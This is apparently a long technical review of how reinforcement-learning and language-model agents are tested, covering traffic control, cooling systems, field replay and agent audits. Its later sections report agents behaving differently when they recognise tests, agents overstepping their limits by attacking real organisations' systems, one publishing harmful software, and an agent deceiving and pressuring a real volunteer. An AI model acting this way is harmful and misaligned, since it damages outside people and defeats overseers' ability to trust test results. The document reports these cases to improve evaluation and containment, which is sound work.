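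The team trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch with one congested junction. They then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs, several traffic jams and different shares of drivers obeying the limits. Next, they ran an open-loop test, in which the controller received live sensor data but did not control the signs. A second paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds that the team revised the algorithm after these tests until its behaviour was satisfactory.

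Open-loop tests are an easy way to include real sensor noise and missing readings. But the traffic never responds to the limits the policy chooses, so the tests cannot show what happens if a sudden limit of 30 makes drivers brake. Simulated drivers did respond to the policy's limits, but real drivers did so only after the launch.

Several rules restrict which speed limits the policy can display. Limits may fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, so the software removes choices that would break this rule before the policy selects one. A speed-matching rule replaces some limits that are far from the actual traffic speed. For example, if the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 47 and the next sign downstream shows 50, the sign shows 50. Other rules enforce the local maximum and prevent a single sign from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours. The traffic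 centre's software then checks the result again.

The table shows how often these rules changed a decision in the first seven weeks, for the 57 signs with a normal maximum of 70.

| | Policy's choice kept | Changed to match traffic speed | Changed to fit neighbouring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 93.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
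| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 86.6% | 11.8% | 1.6% |

Both papers emphasise that the policy is in control up to 98 per cent of the time. This figure is flattering, because a sign fixed at 70 would also need no correction on an empty road at night. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the signs matter most, the rules changed more than one in eight of the policy's decisions. The figures also count a decision as the policy's own even if the software had already removed some of the options, so the share made without any interference may be lower.

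Zhang and colleagues had assumed in training that the sensors would report every minute, but the real ones reported every 30 seconds. They also compared ten sets of simulated observations with ten sets from real rush hours, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one dataset must move to turn it into another. The simulated sets were nearly identical to one another, while the real ones varied from day to day, and the distance between simulated and real sets was larger than the distances within either group. So the simulator was wrong about typical traffic and left out much of its variety.

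Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch because the safety rules rarely intervene, but a speed limit can satisfy every rule and still be a poor choice. The 2025 paper has better evidence because it compares the new system with the conventional algorithm the team had previously used on the same motorway. The new system was 14 per cent more accurate at warning drivers of slow traffic ahead and responded to unexpected congestion with 75 per cent less delay.

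The crash rate also fell by 26 per cent, and the rate of secondary crashes (those that result from an earlier crash) fell by 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call these figures preliminary. They compare one year with another, so they cannot separate the effect of the policy from that of the safety rules, the weather or changes in traffic.

### Cooling systems and balloons

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned without a simulator. The researchers trained it on records from real operation because a detailed physical model of every building would take too much work. The agent controlled the plant that chills water for air conditioning, first at a university and then at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. Its reward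 was higher when the plant used less energy.

To evaluate the agent, the team had it and the conventional controller run the plant on alternate days, so that both had similar weather. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Records of a conventional controller contain little about settings it never chose, so the first real evidence about those settings came from the live building.

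For every decision, the software considers 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. A group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within limits. The software keeps a combination only if, for each upper limit u,

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the amount by which the networks disagree, and α sets the level of caution. Suppose the water must stay below 8°C and α is 1. A combination with a predicted temperature of 7.4 passes if the networks disagree by 0.4 degrees, but not if they disagree by 0.8. This check is only as good as the predictions, since all the networks can be wrong in the same way. The building's own management system therefore performs separate safety checks and can change the settings before they reach the equipment.

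The limits were harder to define than Luo and colleagues had expected. Small violations were acceptable, but the team found it very hard to quantify how much they mattered, and could not guarantee that a future measurement would stay within its limit. They made manual adjustments where necessary. Demand for cooling also varied much more than in Google's data centres, for which the company had developed a similar system.

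The agent retrained every day on the latest data, which complicated testing. A fuzzer that takes 12 hours would finish listing the agent's failures at about the time a new version of the agent was deployed.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say the core algorithm used there is similar to theirs. It is therefore uncertain how many such agents are in use.

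Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons, introduced its navigation agent in stages. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent learned to navigate in simulation. According to Freethink's *AI navigation system teaches itself to steer internet balloons*, the team then flew two balloons over Peru in July 2019, only one of them with the new controller. That balloon stayed closer to its target and used less power. Flying both at once made the comparison fairer because they had roughly the same weather, but one pair is weak evidence, since a small difference in position can put the balloons in different winds. Loon then ran a 39-day experiment with a group of balloons over the Pacific.

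### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Kang and colleagues motivate their comparison of fuzzers partly with an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a driverless Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian. The accident was not shown to be a reinforcement learning failure, and Kang and colleagues refer only to "learning-based" systems. The case is still useful because investigators reconstructed it in detail.

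Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a car in the next lane hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted this. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

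The car then stopped, but it moved off again and dragged her about six metres. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The analysis also found that the software failed to detect where the woman was and incorrectly identified the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

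In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, the collision detection subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should have stayed still, for example if a pedestrian was lying in its path. This is the company's description of the defect, as quoted in a document from the US road safety regulator NHTSA.

A fuzzer that changes only the starting state would have struggled to find this fault. The first impact happens partway through the episode, so a test can reproduce it only if the simulated drivers sometimes hit people and the physics engine moves the victim realistically. If no policy could have avoided the second impact, the reference policy would also fail, and the tester would discard the case as invalid. An episode that ends at the first collision would stop before the car decided whether to pull over.

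A tester could begin a separate episode just after the impact, with the car at rest and a person on the ground in front of it. The oracle would need to change, because Kang and colleagues' CARLA rule would penalise staying still, which is the right response here. The test would also have to include the sensors and the collision detector. If the simulator gave the policy the exact positions of the woman and the car, none of the three errors that Exponent identified could occur.

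### How recorded traffic and flights become tests

The simplest way to use field data is to replay them. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues did this to prepare for a November 2022 trial of 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). The cars controlled only their own speed, and their task was to smooth out the waves of braking that form in dense traffic. In the simulator, a lead car repeated a speed profile recorded on the motorway. In the evaluation, eight groups of cars followed it, each with one automated car ahead of 24 simulated human drivers.

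The lead car can be replayed from a recording because it does not need to react to the traffic behind it. If the cars following the agent were recordings too, they would brake and accelerate as if the agent were not there, and might drive through it. Jang and colleagues therefore simulated the other drivers with equations that calculate each car's acceleration from its speed, the gap in front and the speed of the car ahead. All the cars were in a single lane, so no one could cut into the gap that a smoothing car leaves in front of it, as drivers do on a real motorway.

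The trial's central server also had to suggest speeds to the cars using traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over road segments of 500 to 800 metres. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels three kilometres in that time, or about four to six segments. A simulator that gives the agent current traffic speeds would make the task much easier than it was on the road.

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so replaying it reveals few failures. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used reinforcement learning to make the surrounding traffic more dangerous. The other cars normally behave as in recorded traffic, but at critical moments a trained network can make one of them endanger the car being tested, for example by cutting in. The car being tested doesn't have to use reinforcement learning.

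Such a network is hard to train because very few moments in ordinary driving affect whether a crash happens. If only one step in 1,000 matters, standard training still gives all 1,000 steps credit for the crash, so the useful information almost disappears in the noise from the other 999. Feng and colleagues remove the steps that are not critical to safety and join up the rest, which is why they call the method dense. Michigan Engineering (2023) explains that test vehicles then encounter more rare events in less time.

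The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving and used importance weights to convert the results back to normal traffic. If the same speedup applied to the earlier example, the 300 million miles without a dangerous event would fall to between 3,000 and 300,000 miles. A team could drive 3,000 miles on a test track.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a track, where a real car drove on real roads among virtual vehicles. The test therefore included real brakes and tyres without the risk of a real crash. However, a camera cannot see a virtual car, so unless the team also generates artificial sensor data, such a test does not check whether the car would have detected the danger in time.

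The speed-up also depends on a good model of ordinary traffic. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from the research centre that co-funded the work, mentions recordings from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit as a source for simulations at the Mcity test site. A failure rate based on such recordings applies to those intersections and may be wrong for a motorway or another country. If the model leaves out a dangerous driving behaviour, the trained cars will never show it, however adversarial their training.

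Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella proposed a similar idea for drones in a 2023 paper on generating simulated tests "in the neighborhood of real flights". The tester reproduces a recorded flight in the simulator and then changes it slightly, for example by moving an obstacle half a metre closer to the route. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), by some of the same researchers, cites the 2023 paper.

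A scenario based on a real flight is more plausible than a random one, because something very similar has already happened. The recording also serves as the physical half of a paired test, so the tester can check whether the simulated drone follows the real path before changing anything. If it does not, there is little reason to trust the simulator's results half a metre away.

The disadvantage is that the tests stay close to what operators have already tried. If nobody has flown the drone in strong wind, small changes to the records will not produce a test with storm conditions. Larger changes can, but the tester can no longer be sure that the situation is realistic.

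### Failures that field records miss

The number of decisions in a field record can overstate how much independent evidence it contains. The signs on Interstate 24 made about 35 million decisions in six months, but decisions made 30 seconds apart usually concern the same traffic jam, and six months contain only about 130 weekday afternoons. If a type of failure can happen at most once per afternoon and never happened, the rule of three implies that it could still occur on up to 3 / 130, or 2.3 per cent, of afternoons. There is even less evidence about snow or closed lanes, which occurred on fewer days.

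Many near misses never enter the public record. NHTSA's reporting order had yielded two reports of Cruise crashes involving pedestrians. Its investigators also used public reports to identify two cases of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. An operator may have logged many more such cases, but outsiders learn of them only if the operator publishes them or a witness speaks up.

Operators have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. Cruise acknowledges in a statement that California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits partly because, according to the department, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at their meeting the next morning. According to Luu's notes on the investigation report, more than 100 employees knew about it by then. A law firm hired by Cruise wrote the report, which did not assess the general safety of the cars.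 Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also a client of the firm and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Even Koopman's (2024) independent analysis, which Kang and colleagues cite, had to rely on this report and a redacted version of Exponent's findings.

Published data can also be unhelpful even when no one is trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues released their control algorithm with a recording of its inputs and decisions, which is more than most operators release. But the recording covers a typical morning rush hour, and data from the worst hour of the year would be more useful for finding failures.

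Finally, a good safety layer makes the policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 decisions and the safety layer blocks 99 per cent of those choices. The field record then shows one dangerous action in 100,000 decisions. If engineers later move the policy to a system with weaker checks, the risk could rise a hundredfold even though the policy has not changed.

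Some corrections are routine and should not be counted as policy errors. Over all 67 signs, the rule for local maximum limits changed 16.1 per cent of westbound decisions, because a few signs have a maximum below 70 and the policy does not account for this. An operator who wants to learn about the policy should therefore record what it proposed, what the safety layer did instead, and why. A tester can then replay the serious cases in a simulator with the safety layer switched off, which would be unsafe on a motorway.

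## Language-model agents in realistic tests

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions and carries them out through software tools, which may let it read files, run commands or search the web. Developers usually train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. One advantage over testing a robot is that part of the environment can be real, because a copy of a program on a test machine behaves like the original. But many tasks also involve other people, live websites or other organisations' computers, which a tester has to either imitate or connect to the agent.

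### Test inputs and oracles

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes a command-line task as a triple (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E is the software environment, and G is the grader, a program that checks the result. The test input is I and E, and E contains every file, setting and installed tool. A tester can't vary E by adding a little random noise, as MDPFuzz does with the positions of cars, because changing one character in a file may make no difference or may stop a program from starting.

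The tester can also change the tools' replies to the agent during the episode. This is realistic because real tools time out or return old information without warning, whereas rearranging traffic in the middle of a drive creates impossible situations. In the smart-home tests of Zhan and colleagues, for example, the software sometimes reported the wrong state just after a command.

A grading program works well when the task has a checkable result, such as a file with the right contents. Checking whether an agent was honest or respected its instructions is much harder to program, so testers often use another language model as a judge, but judges can disagree badly. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had two models score the same tests of Claude Opus 4.8. On whether the agent had put a user's request above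 its standing instructions, one judge never gave more than 4 out of 10, while the other gave 5 or more in 17 cases, typically where the first judge had assessed the agent's behaviour as admirable.

### Breaking an agent's assumptions

Singh and colleagues built AGNI, a program that looks for changes likely to disrupt an agent's usual way of working. The language model GPT-5.5 does all the work that requires judgement:

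1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a folder being writable.
3. It proposes changes that each break one of these assumptions but leave the instruction and the success criterion alone. For each change, it writes the new environment and a new solution.
4. AGNI checks that the new solution works and that the old one fails. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts.
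5. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts. AGNI rejects the task if an attempt succeeded without adapting to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat.

In one task, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as ERROR. AGNI saved the logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. One run of GPT-5.5 reported zero for every word. A run of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files, identified the encoding and got the counts right. Other changes included a repeated header in a data file, a setting that altered file names inside an archive, and a command that returned an error instead of starting a server.

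Step 4 is another version of the check with a reference policy and has the same weakness. If GPT-5.5 solves a changed task 10 per cent of the time, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight attempts fail and AGNI discards the task. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models under test, so this selection probably inflates its score. Step 5 removes the tasks on which agents are most likely to cheat, which a tester who wants to study cheating should keep.

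The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model succeeded on 140 pairs of tasks from the Endless Terminals collection and 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model tried every version five times.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
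| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks. GPT-5.5's failure rate on Endless Terminals rose more than eightfold, from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent, so anyone who relied on the original tasks would have underestimated how often it fails on the changed ones.

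Changing the tasks affected the models' rankings less than their failure rates. On Endless Terminals, the rank correlation between the original and changed tasks is about 0.79, and the original tasks correctly separate the four strongest models from the three weakest. They are less useful for choosing among the strongest. For example, GPT-5.4-mini came second on the original tasks in both collections but fourth on the changed ones.

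The changes also disrupted models other than the one AGNI used to design them. Across the test sets, 91 to 99 per cent of runs encountered the changed part of the environment, and at most 2.7 per cent succeeded by going round it.

Agents often noticed that something was wrong but didn't work out how to respond. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80 per cent of runs on Endless Terminals, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47.1 per cent. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instruction, the models regained an average of 72 per cent of their lost performance.

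The team also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. Training on ordinary tasks raised its success rate on the original Endless Terminals tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent, but its success rate on the changed ones rose only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent. When changed tasks made up half of the training set, the model solved 27.6 per cent of the changed test tasks, and its success rate on the originals hardly fell.

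On changed tasks from a third collection, TB-Lite, the same addition raised success only from 2.7 to 4.1 per cent. AGNI generated the changes for training and for both tests, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of changes AGNI tends to make. Similarly, the walking agents that Kang and colleagues retrained improved mainly when tested with the fuzzer that had supplied the failures they were trained on.

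### Scoring plausibility and implementation separately

A change to the environment may be unrealistic, or it may be realistic but badly implemented. Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model give each change two scores, one for how plausibly it could occur in a real deployment and one for how faithfully the test environment implements it.

The blocked server command shows why both matter. An administrator could well forbid users to start servers in the background. AGNI imitated this restriction with a script that intercepts the command and returns an error, but the agent could still run the original command by its full path or start the server without that command. A real restriction might well block all of these routes.

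The team used the scores to select a varied test set, with changes that scored low, medium and high on each scale. They did not exclude any change for scoring low, so the averages in the table mix likely events with unlikely ones. An operator should look at the high-scoring changes separately.

### Changing the advice in the prompt

A tester can also keep the task the same and vary the guidance the agent gets. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied playbooks, short pieces of advice that a language model writes after reading an agent's earlier attempts. Playbooks raised the success rate by up to 23.6 percentage points in ALFWorld, a simple text-based household simulation.

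The benefits were much less certain in simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. The team tested 135 combinations of playbook, model and type of business, and only one effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the other effects may be real, but a developer would have expected far more benefit from the ALFWorld results alone.

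Even in ALFWorld, the result depended on how the model chose its next word. One playbook helped a small model when it always chose the most likely word, but clearly harmed the same model when it chose with a little randomness.

Success rates can also hide problems when the oracle checks only the final answer. The team wrote a playbook for a web research task using agents that could hold about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) in memory, then gave it to an agent with room for 128,000. That agent's tool calls rose from 10.4 to 24.7 per task, and the share of runs in which it repeated an identical search rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

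### How often models recognise a test

Unlike a walking robot, a language model may behave differently when it notices signs of a test. It may behave better than it would in use, or treat its actions as harmless because nothing seems real.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation for the model under test, plays the user and writes the tool replies. According to earlier work they cite, some models said they suspected they were being tested in 17 to 21 per cent of such audits. When models compared an audit with a record of real use, they rated the audit less realistic 95 per cent of the time.

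These figures differ so much because they measure different things. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting stated suspicions gives a lower bound. Asking a model to compare two records measures what it can detect when told to look, which is probably closer to an upper bound.

The gap between the bounds can be large. In one experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits of Claude Opus 4.7 more realistic, and the model's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19 to below 1 on a scale of 0 to 100. But when asked to compare pairs of records, the model still identified the audit as the less realistic one in 89 per cent of pairs. A tester who measured only voiced suspicion would have concluded that the problem was solved.

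### Two ways to make audits more realistic

The first of the team's two methods, critique refinement, uses more computing time on every message. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool reply. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses between the old and new versions. After two rounds, the copy picks a winner from the four drafts in a knockout tournament.

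The second method, DISH, runs the model inside the software that customers use, such as the coding tool Claude Code. The model receives the same standing instructions and tool descriptions as in deployment, while the auditor still controls what happens in the scenario.

To measure realism, the team showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one record of real use and asked which was more realistic. The table shows how often the copy chose the audit. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit 50 per cent of the time.

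| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audits, standard | 10% | 2% | 1% | 14% |
| General audits, critique refinement | 26% | 7% | 6% | 23% |
| Coding audits, standard | 9% | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Coding audits, DISH | 21% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified nearly every audit. DISH's improvements were statistically significant only on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

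The gains from critique refinement may also be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model selected the drafts and judged the finished audits. The measure depends on the judge's skill. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, rated standard audits as more realistic than real conversations 66 per cent of the time.

Many of these audits involve dramatic situations that would look suspicious in any environment, such as an opportunity for the agent to sabotage a competitor. The team therefore ran a separate test with ordinary tasks. Researchers at an AI safety programme donated 50 records of their own work with Claude Code. The auditor received the first user message from each record and tried to recreate what followed. A copy of the tested model then compared each recreation with the original twice, once in each order, which gave 100 judgements per model.

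Critique refinement increased how often each of the four models in this test judged a recreation more realistic than the real session, by 11 to 26 percentage points. DISH increased it by 6 to 16 points on three of them but not on Opus 4.7, and combining the methods brought no consistent further gain. Even with the best single method, and with an identical, harmless task, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still identified the real session more than 80 per cent of the time. The records all come from safety researchers and cover only the work up to the second user message, so the gap may differ for other users or longer sessions.

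The auditor also sometimes drifted away from what it was supposed to test as it made its messages more natural. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other models.

Using computing time for more attempts can also be better than using it to make tests more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the standard auditor 235 turns instead of 30, which took roughly as much computing as critique refinement, and let it try several approaches. The worst behaviour it provoked was worse than the worst in the refined audits, but its audits were less realistic. A tester who only wants to find failures may prefer the extra attempts, as long as the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a likely test.

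### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The audits give some evidence that it does. With critique refinement, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as one would expect if these models had been behaving better than they normally would. But the scores fell for GPT-5.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that the refined audits were longer than the standard ones, put less pressure on the agent and introduced harmful requests more gradually. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the standard audit, a manager ordered it to stand down while the company was about to file false figures, and GPT-5.5 disobeyed and alerted the regulator. In the refined audit, nobody gave such an order and no false report was imminent, so GPT-5.5 raised the matter internally, and its score improved because the situation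 was milder.

These scores therefore can't show how much of the change is due to agents recognizing the test. To measure this, an experiment would have to keep the requests and pressure the same and change only the details that reveal a test.

### When test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, then reviewed 141,006 test runs and described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

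The agents had to find hidden information on the network of a fictional company. They were told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left them with access to the internet. When the agents came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Realistic tests make this mistake easier because an agent should expect the simulated targets to look real.

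The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. As a result, harmful software it had published ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the Mythos 5 case suggests that a model's belief about whether it is in a test can greatly affect its behavior.

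The review also missed a case. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that its automated search had overlooked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI considered this its clearest example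 of an agent deceiving a real person without being specifically told to.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for one. AISI tested them in 43 and 35 runs respectively. These counts are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Testers can reset a virtual machine after each episode, but that doesn't undo changes an agent has made on the internet.

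In some runs, an error in the instructions also contributed to the rule-breaking by making the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI now plans to check that every task can be solved by the intended route.

### Balancing realism and containment

A live connection lets the agent interact with real websites and people, but its failures can harm them. A sealed environment prevents this harm but has to imitate the outside world, and strong models can usually tell that it is an imitation. This trade-off is especially difficult for a fuzzer, which tries to make the agent fail as often as possible.

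A test of how reliably a product works should include the product's safeguards, since the operator will deploy them too. Including them improves both realism and containment. Anthropic and AISI switched off safeguards that customers' versions have because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic believes that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents.

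Testers can also restrict the internet connection to what the task requires. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a local copy of those tools might have been enough. The institute is now adding finer network controls to these tests and will require a reason for each decision to allow access. Blocked websites may look suspicious to an agent, but many company networks also block websites.

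A third possibility is to use real software with simulated consequences, as DISH does. The agent sees the instructions and tools of the actual product, but the tester controls the replies, so a message to a stranger can stay inside the test. However, the results on the 50 donated records show that strong models still notice the difference between the simulation and real use.

Recorded conversations make tests more realistic at little risk. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which researchers remove identifying details from real conversations and have a new model continue them. Models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as in ordinary use. As with replayed traffic, the recorded people can't react to the new model, so the method works better for the next few steps than for long tasks.

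Clear instructions about which systems are off limits would also help. Anthropic thinks such instructions would probably have kept its agents off the internet. However, they change the test if the deployed agent won't receive them, and some agents may ignore them. AISI holds that containment should not depend on the agent's restraint, so it is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during the test. Anthropic's agents were told that their environment was sealed, but nobody had checked. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run could have revealed the open connection.

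## What a realistic environment for agent fuzzing must contain

Testers must be able to check whether an environment is realistic, so each component needs a definition, a check and an estimate of the effort it takes. What counts as realistic also depends on where the agent will work, and Kang and colleagues don't say what vehicle their CARLA agent would drive. Suppose a company wants to install it in a delivery van that works in one town, in daylight, in dry weather or rain, at up to 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

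### Situations the van can meet

The test-input space is the set of starting situations that the fuzzer can generate. Each situation should be possible, and the tester should know roughly how often it occurs. For the van, the tester would supplement a reference policy with rules that exclude most impossible cases before the run. Every vehicle must occupy a lane, face the right way and keep a metre from its neighbours, and an open path must lead to the destination.

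*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can apply such rules. To describe an overtaking manoeuvre, for example, the tester states that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. A solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, a motion planner turns the sequence into drivable paths, and a monitor rejects any simulation that no longer matches the description. The program runs in CommonRoad, a different driving framework, so the company would have to connect it to CARLA. It produces scenarios within minutes, but at two minutes each, 1,400 scenarios would take about 47 hours, so the company would need to prepare them in advance or use many processors.

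RoadLogic starts every vehicle from rest, as Pang and colleagues did with the agent's car. The van's tester could let a simple autopilot drive for the first 50 of the 200 steps and then hand over to the agent, so that some tests begin at full speed.

The inputs should also include faulty equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and routine; critical scenarios, which include rare events and extreme conditions such as low sun dazzling a camera; and failure scenarios, which involve defects in the vehicle. The CARLA inputs describe routes, weather and vehicles but no defects, so the tester would need to add some, such as a dead camera or weak brakes.

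Someone can check the feasibility rules by watching 100 randomly chosen starts for impossible ones, which takes an hour or two. If there are none, the true share of impossible starts is probably below 3 per cent. The company can check the frequencies by recording its human-driven vans, holding back a fifth of the recordings and comparing that fifth with the tests. If it rains on 12 per cent of the held-back journeys and in 30 per cent of the tests, each rainy test gets a weight of 0.4 in the failure-rate estimate. Recording is cheap for a company that already runs vans, but someone has to label the situations, and rare ones take a long time to collect.

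### Sensors, controls and other road users

The simulated sensors, delays and actuators should behave like the van's. To give the policy realistic estimates of other vehicles' positions, the company could simulate camera images and run the van's object detector on them, or take the exact positions and add errors measured on the van. Adding measured errors needs much less computing, but it covers only the kinds of error engineers have already seen.

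Delays are easier to check. An engineer puts an obstacle in front of the van, measures the time until the brakes act, and repeats the test in simulation. At 50 kilometres per hour, an extra 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Tyre grip can matter more. The braking distance is

v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the grip and g the acceleration due to gravity. This gives about 12 metres at μ = 0.8 and 25 metres at μ = 0.4, so grip should be one of the numbers that the fuzzer varies. The European Commission gives friction as an example of a test-site property that has to match the conditions of use, and manufacturers must also show that the system works at every permitted load.

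These measurements might take a few days. Camera images probably add more time, because they slow down every episode. If they double the episode length from 18 to 36 seconds, only 1,200 episodes fit in 12 hours.

The other road users should react to the van. To check this, the tester runs one scenario twice and makes the van brake hard in one of the runs. If the driver behind behaves identically in both, the simulator is only replaying recorded traffic. The reactions should also be realistic, because simulated drivers who always stop in time hide the van's dangerous habits, and those who never do produce false failures. The company can fit the simulated drivers' reaction times and following distances to its recordings, which takes engineering time but little computing.

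### The whole system and its requirements

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a way to state what a test covers. They describe a deployed system as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the software around it, E the environment, and U the person or organisation that gives it a task and the authority to act. They developed this for language-model agents, but it fits the van too. M is the driving policy, and H includes the object detector, the emergency brake and the rule for pulling over after a collision. E is the town, and U is the company, which chooses the delivery addresses. A test of M in another environment is weak evidence about S.

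The tester should therefore run the software version that the company will release, with its safety layer switched on, and record the policy's proposals as well as the van's actions. The tester can check that the layer is present by sending a dangerous command and seeing whether the command has any effect. The main drawback is speed, since production software may run only in real time or on the van's own computer.

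The oracle should be based on stated requirements. If it counts collisions and late arrivals alike, as in the original CARLA tests, a fuzzer that finds 100 late arrivals appears as successful as one that finds 100 collisions. For the van, the oracle would report collisions, near misses, traffic violations, obstruction and late arrival separately, and record the impact speed of each collision. It can identify near misses by time to collision, which is the distance to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed. A van 10 metres behind a car and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

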